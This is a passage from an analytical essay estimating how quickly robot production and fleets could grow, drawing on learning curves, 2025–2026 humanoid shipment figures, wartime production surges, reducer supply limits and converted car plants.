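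Delays between paying for a robot and putting it to work would also keep doublings long. If each robot pays for itself in six months and never wears out, and the delay is six months, the fleet doubles in about seven months. If robots became a thousand times cheaper but the delay stayed the same, the fleet would take about 24 days to double, so it would grow only nine times as fast. Doublings of a few hours would need factories and supply chains to work enormously faster, as well as more cheaply.

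Forethought cautions that if some other kind of machine, factory or infrastructure got cheaper more slowly than robots did, and nothing could replace it, it could slow growth and lengthen the doubling time.

### Whether factories and power stations would get cheaper too

That caveat applies well before the energy limit, because it undermines the inference that cheaper robots mean faster growth. Suppose a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months and factories account for 20% of its price. Once the owners have to pay for new factories, the fleet takes 13 months to double. Even if everything except the factories became free, doubling would still take 11 months.

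Even if robots and factories both cost half as much, the growth rate wouldn't quite double. In Binder's model, making robots and computers free barely speeds up the whole economy.

The products of older industries are also likely to get cheaper more slowly. In *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's power sector, the same number of extra sales cuts the cost of a new technology more than that of a mature one. Ten thousand more humanoids could double the number ever made, whereas ten thousand more lathes would barely change the total. In Binder's fastest transition without construction delays, the robot fleet grows from almost nothing to 20 million in about the time that energy output doubles twice, so robots would have had ten or more doublings in which to get cheaper and power stations about two.

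Some of the older technologies might not get cheaper at all. Nagy and colleagues didn't expect the cost of coal-fired electricity to fall. The slowest of the energy technologies in Forethought's table need ten doublings to halve their cost. If the whole industrial system improved that slowly, the endless series of doublings would take about 15 years in total instead of 4.8.

Robots would probably get cheaper quickly during the early doublings without making the whole system double much faster. The robot fleet could still grow faster while existing factories and power stations had spare capacity. After that, growth would depend mainly on the cost of buildings, heavy machinery and energy.

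### Whether smarter designers would learn faster

Learning curves come from industries in which people did the design work. A reader of Forethought's note argued that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve a cost, because it could learn more from each experiment and each robot built. A co-author replied that the gain would come only once. If AI learned ten times as much from every robot, a fleet of 10 billion would reach the doubling time that would otherwise take 100 billion. After that, costs would fall along the same curve.

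The reader suspected that the curve itself would be steeper, because modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. The author objected that with a steeper curve, AI's advantage over people would keep growing, from ten times as much learning per robot to more than a thousand times, and saw no reason why it should. The reader answered that the advantage does keep growing when people reach a plateau and can't lower the cost further by making more units.

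They ended up closer together. The author agreed that people might get stuck where AI would not, and that AI might find new ways of organising research that gave it a huge advantage, as the scientific method did for people. If those improvements arrived gradually, they would look much like a steeper curve.

The choice between the two views affects the early years less than one might expect from the argument. If three doublings halve the cost of a robot, a tenfold gain in learning at the start would cut that cost by a little over half, and the endless series of doublings would take about 2.2 years instead of 4.8. If the curve were instead twice as steep, so that one and a half doublings halved the cost, the series would take 2.7 years. Both totals assume that factories and power stations get cheaper as fast as robots do.

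AI might also lower robot costs before many robots exist. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* distinguishes learning through production from learning through research, which depends on the research budget. Cheap AI researchers could redesign motors, gearboxes and assembly lines without waiting for the fleet to double, but it would take many of them. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the usual doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

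## How fast robot numbers grow now and could grow after a jump in demand

Until robots can build robots, people have to expand production with ordinary factories and suppliers. The larger this industry gets by then, the fewer doublings remain before there are hundreds of millions of robots. Humanoid production now doubles about every six months, but from a tiny base, while the much larger stock of industrial robots takes about seven years to double. Denain and Rivière estimate that if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories could be making a few million a year, and perhaps ten million, three years later.

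### Production in 2025

The table gives their estimates for five kinds of robot. The doubling times are for yearly production and are based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
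| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months. At that pace, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, not far below the 90 million cars the world makes now. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, which takes new factories and new suppliers. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many robots employers would buy to do useful work.

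The current trend is still some evidence of how fast robot numbers could grow. Humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other goods did at a similar stage, and makers have barely started to automate their assembly lines, because demand hasn't required it.

Quadrupeds are a better guide because demand for them comes from work they actually do, inspecting and guarding sites. Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

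Even the number of humanoids made in 2025 is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same total as Denain and Rivière. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, with Tesla and Figure each shipping a few hundred or fewer, according to Fortune (2026). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The IFR left out consumer and military robots and required a humanoid to operate autonomously.

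### Humanoids in 2026

Research firms disagree just as much about shipments in the first half of 2026, but those that published growth rates reported similar ones. Counterpoint Research (2026) put shipments at over 22,000. GDN Online (2026) reported the figures from Smart Analytics Global, and 聯合新聞網's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* (2026) reported those from IDC and Frost & Sullivan.

| Research firm | Humanoids, first half of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Implied doubling time |
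|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 3.7 times | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Nearly 4 times | About 6 months |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times | 5 months |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | Not given | – |

Growth may have slowed a little since then. Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That is about 45% more than the average quarter in the first half of the year, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. A single quarter is weak evidence, since the timing of large orders can change its total.

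Useful work still accounts for a small part of the demand. In April, IDC (2026) estimated that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Manufacturing made up 13% of Counterpoint's total for the first half of the year and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Most of the third quarter's growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, and IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers typically have fewer than a hundred humanoids in a plant, and that some have fewer than ten.

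Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Their combined share would have to roughly quadruple in a year. There are some signs of a shift toward these industries. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

Forecasters expect each doubling to take longer. Smart Analytics Global predicts 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and half a million for 2030, a doubling about every 16 months. Bank of America's forecasts of 90,000 and 1.2 million for the same years imply a doubling about every 13 months. In April, IDC predicted 510,000 for 2030, and it later raised that to over 750,000.

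### Industrial robots

In 2025 Forethought estimated that the number of working industrial robots in the world had last doubled in about six years. Doubling now seems to take longer, based on the newest figures from the International Federation of Robotics. The number took nearly seven years to double to five million, and at the latest growth rate of 9% a year, it would take eight to double again. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025, of which roughly 190,000 replaced retired ones.

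China accounted for practically all the growth in installations. Its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, almost 60,000 more than in 2024. The worldwide total rose by about the same amount, from the 542,000 that IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) gives for 2024, so the rest of the world installed about as many robots as it had the year before. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

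Denain and Rivière's eight-year doubling time for arms may be too short for recent years. By the IFR's count, installations grew only about 9% in total between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace they would take about 25 years to double. They slightly more than doubled over the ten years to 2024. The IFR expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, a pace that would double them in ten years.

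Sales of professional service robots, which mostly carry goods, clean or serve customers, rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to IFR (2026). At that rate, sales would double in about three years.

All of these trends are far slower than the yearly doubling that the payback and factory calculations give. Those calculations assume robots that can do far more than today's, so the current trends don't contradict them. But production would have to speed up enormously to reach that rate, and the best evidence on how quickly factories can do that comes from earlier emergencies.

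### Wars and other sudden jumps in demand

Denain and Rivière looked for cases where demand for a complicated product jumped. For each, they compared how fast yearly production grew before and after the jump. A growth factor of 2 means factories made twice as much as in the previous year.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | After divided by before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
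| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a jump in demand multiplies the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes the largest increase, for rubber, and the smallest, for drones. The United States needed four years to build a rubber industry from almost nothing, even with heavy government funding and wartime urgency. Drone makers in the Ukraine war began in small workshops, without purpose-built factories, and reached more than two million drones a year.

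To apply this to humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that growth in humanoid production will by then have slowed to a doubling every nine months, with output at about 200,000 a year. That looks realistic so far. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 correspond to 64,000 a year, which would grow to about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027 if they doubled every nine months.

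Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years, 200,000 a year becomes

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million, or 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million.

Denain and Rivière give the range as 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Using the same method, they estimate that quadrupeds would double every five to eight months, and arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

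The upper end for humanoids seems too high, because no product in the table grew 5.5-fold a year, even in wartime. That figure comes from speeding up a trend that was already unusually fast and that Denain and Rivière call anomalous. If humanoid production instead grew as fast as American fighter production did in wartime, it would reach about 4 million a year. If it grew as fast as wartime tank production, it would reach about 18 million.

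Wartime production may overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Governments at war can order whole industries to switch products, which no robot company can do. But robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so investors would have more money and stronger reasons to remove obstacles to production.

### Factories

After a jump in demand, robot production can't grow much until new factories are ready, because existing ones can't make much more than they were built for. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after construction started, and car assembly is more like humanoid assembly than most manufacturing is. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory in China would take six to nine months if cost didn't matter. It usually takes 10 to 12 months there, and two years or more in most Western countries.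 Much of that time goes into installing and testing the production line and training people to run it.

Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. Conversion would save little time in China, where new plants are built about as quickly.

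### The gears in the joints

Robot makers could get most parts easily. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The hardest parts to get would be precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into enough force to lift a limb.

The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. Factories worldwide make about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year. Each supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids:

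3,000,000/6 = 2,000,000/4 = 500,000.

That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. It is a theoretical maximum, since it assumes humanoids get every reducer in the world, including those that would otherwise go into industrial arms and other machines. The supply of a third kind, the compact strain wave gear used in wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million humanoids.

Reducer suppliers can expand. They have to machine parts to within micrometres, but this is far easier than making computer chips and doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accept lower profits than the established Japanese firms. They also work close to the robot makers, so they can improve designs faster. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any jump in demand. With a jump, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold,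 enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

More dexterous hands would lower that number. If makers copied Tesla's very complex hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, many of them smaller than those suppliers now make in quantity. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would hold back early growth, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. But robots that build other robots might need it, so the parts shortage could be worse for the robots that most affect how fast the fleet doubles.

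### What factories could make by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's estimates are lower when they consider factories and reducers together than when they use past emergencies. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid growth.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Their judgement | What it would take |
|---:|---|---|
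| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | Reducer output grows about as suppliers already plan |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | Reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories finish on time |
| Over 15 million | Things would have to go unusually well | An exceptional increase in reducers, and probably simple hands |

Even the lowest range is above the forecasts of 500,000 to 1.2 million for 2030, presumably because those forecasters don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do.

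For quadrupeds, which are simpler to make and need fewer reducers, the central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year. The judgements for humanoids seem sound for an industry run by people. The main doubt is whether reducer output can grow 10-fold in three years. In the wartime table, only output of synthetic rubber and American tanks and fighter planes grew faster.

### Converting car plants

Todd thinks converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year, 100 times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. Shulman's interview with Patel also covers how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. Todd's calculation compares weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each:

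90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg.

A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd halves this to allow for losses in conversion, which leaves about 840 million, and rounds up to a billion. He thinks factories might reach that number in under five years, and cites the car companies that switched to making tanks and planes during the Second World War.

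The calculation shows that the car industry handles enough material for a billion robots a year. But a factory's output also depends on how many parts it has to assemble, and a robot has far more powered joints than a car. Estimating from floor space gives a much lower figure. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate 0.09 humanoids per square foot for Agility's RoboFab at 60% of its planned output. At that rate, the world's car plants would make about 80 million humanoids a year.

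The estimate based on floor space may be too pessimistic, because a large plant designed around small machines might fit more production lines into the same building. But RoboFab was making only 150 to 500 robots a year when Denain and Rivière wrote, so even the figure of 0.09 relies on hoped-for output.

Parts are a more serious problem. The next table shows how much the world's output of each part would have to grow to make a billion robots a year, based on Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids present output could supply.

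| Part | Humanoids that today's output could supply | Growth needed for a billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 800-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 670-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 220-fold |

Denain and Rivière think they may have underestimated the supply of some of these parts, because makers publish little about their output. But a two- or threefold underestimate would hardly matter. Making even 80 million robots a year would take 160 times today's supply of reducers, while they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is possible in three years. Batteries would be much easier to supply, since a billion robots with batteries the size of the NEO's would take less than half of the world's present battery output.

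Converting the final assembly plants would therefore not be enough. The reader who told Todd that mass production could take 20 years also pointed out that car plants are surrounded by suppliers, with makers of motors, pumps and seats nearby and their own suppliers further out. A plant stops when one part runs short. The same reader thought robots need much finer tolerances than cars. An electric car, by contrast, is fairly simple, with a body on top of a flat base that holds a battery and motors.

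Todd's five years would also require production to double every three and a half months, since going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes almost 17 doublings. The fastest growth in the wartime table was in synthetic rubber production, which doubled about every five and a half months.

Todd allows for most of this. He warns that another part, such as a sensor, could become the limit, and that the expansion would probably take much longer if car plants couldn't be used. If production then doubled once a year, as Tesla's car output did in some years, reaching a billion would take 17 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant similarly expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

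Converted car plants could help significantly in making the first tens of millions of robots, especially in the West. Production of a billion robots a year within five years is not credible unless robots and AI also transform the industries that make the parts.

### Binder's transition from today's economy

Binder instead models the same period by assuming an economy in which machines can do every job from the first day. Without construction delays, the robot fleet in his model reaches 20 million in about four years.

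Binder's early figures are close to Denain and Rivière's, which he uses as a check. If factories were making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, they would have made roughly 4 to 8 million in total by then. One more year at the same rate would bring the fleet to about 10 to 18 million four years after the jump in demand, compared with Binder's figure of 20 million.

The agreement is somewhat surprising, since his model includes no delay while the first robot factories open and no shortage of reducers. However, its robots can build things from the start, whereas people do all the building in Denain and Rivière's scenario. These differences have opposite effects, so the match only loosely supports the estimate of around ten million robots after four years.

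Binder also works through a simpler case that explains why the starting size matters less than one might expect. Investors use part of today's output to set up a separate, fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of GDP each year, about the share the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in around five years. With only 0.1%, it takes around twelve. Starting 130 times smaller adds only seven years because seven doublings make up the difference.

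The timing also depends on how much people save and how long new capital takes to come into use. Binder finds that if people save half their income and the delay is six months, energy output first doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If they save 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. He notes that investors might also be slow to redirect their money at first, but the economy may already have shifted towards making machinery by the time machines can do every job.

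### From ten million robots to a billion

Denain and Rivière assume throughout that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, because these would make little difference until a large number of capable ones were at work. They expect such robots to speed up factory building and the supply of parts after the first few waves of production. Their ranges are therefore rough estimates of how large the fleet might be when it could start doubling about once a year.

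Going from 10 million robots to a billion is a 100-fold increase, which takes 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100). The table shows how many years this would take for different starting points.

| Fleet at the start | Doublings to a billion | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 100 million | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

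Even if the fleet doubled every year, growing from 10 million robots to a billion would take about six and a half years. Building the first 10 million would take about four years, so the fleet would reach a billion roughly ten and a half years after the jump in demand. Binder's fleet would reach a billion in a little under ten years if it kept doubling yearly from 20 million.

Falling costs could shorten this time. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the robot population, 10 million robots would become a billion in just under four years. But that requires factories, power stations and parts suppliers to get cheaper and faster along with the robots.

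AI could also speed up growth while people still do the physical work, by designing production lines, finding suppliers and instructing new workers. Todd guesses that an expansion aided by superintelligent AI could be 2 to 10 times as fast as any in the past. That would shorten his 17 years of yearly doublings to between about 20 months and eight and a half years. Twenty months seems hard to achieve, because factories take at least six months to build and gear makers would have to expand 2,000-fold.

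Starting with a larger fleet would save time more predictably. If converted car plants and their suppliers could bring the fleet to 100 million robots before robots took over production, the fleet would need 3.3 fewer doublings, saving a little over three years at one doubling a year.
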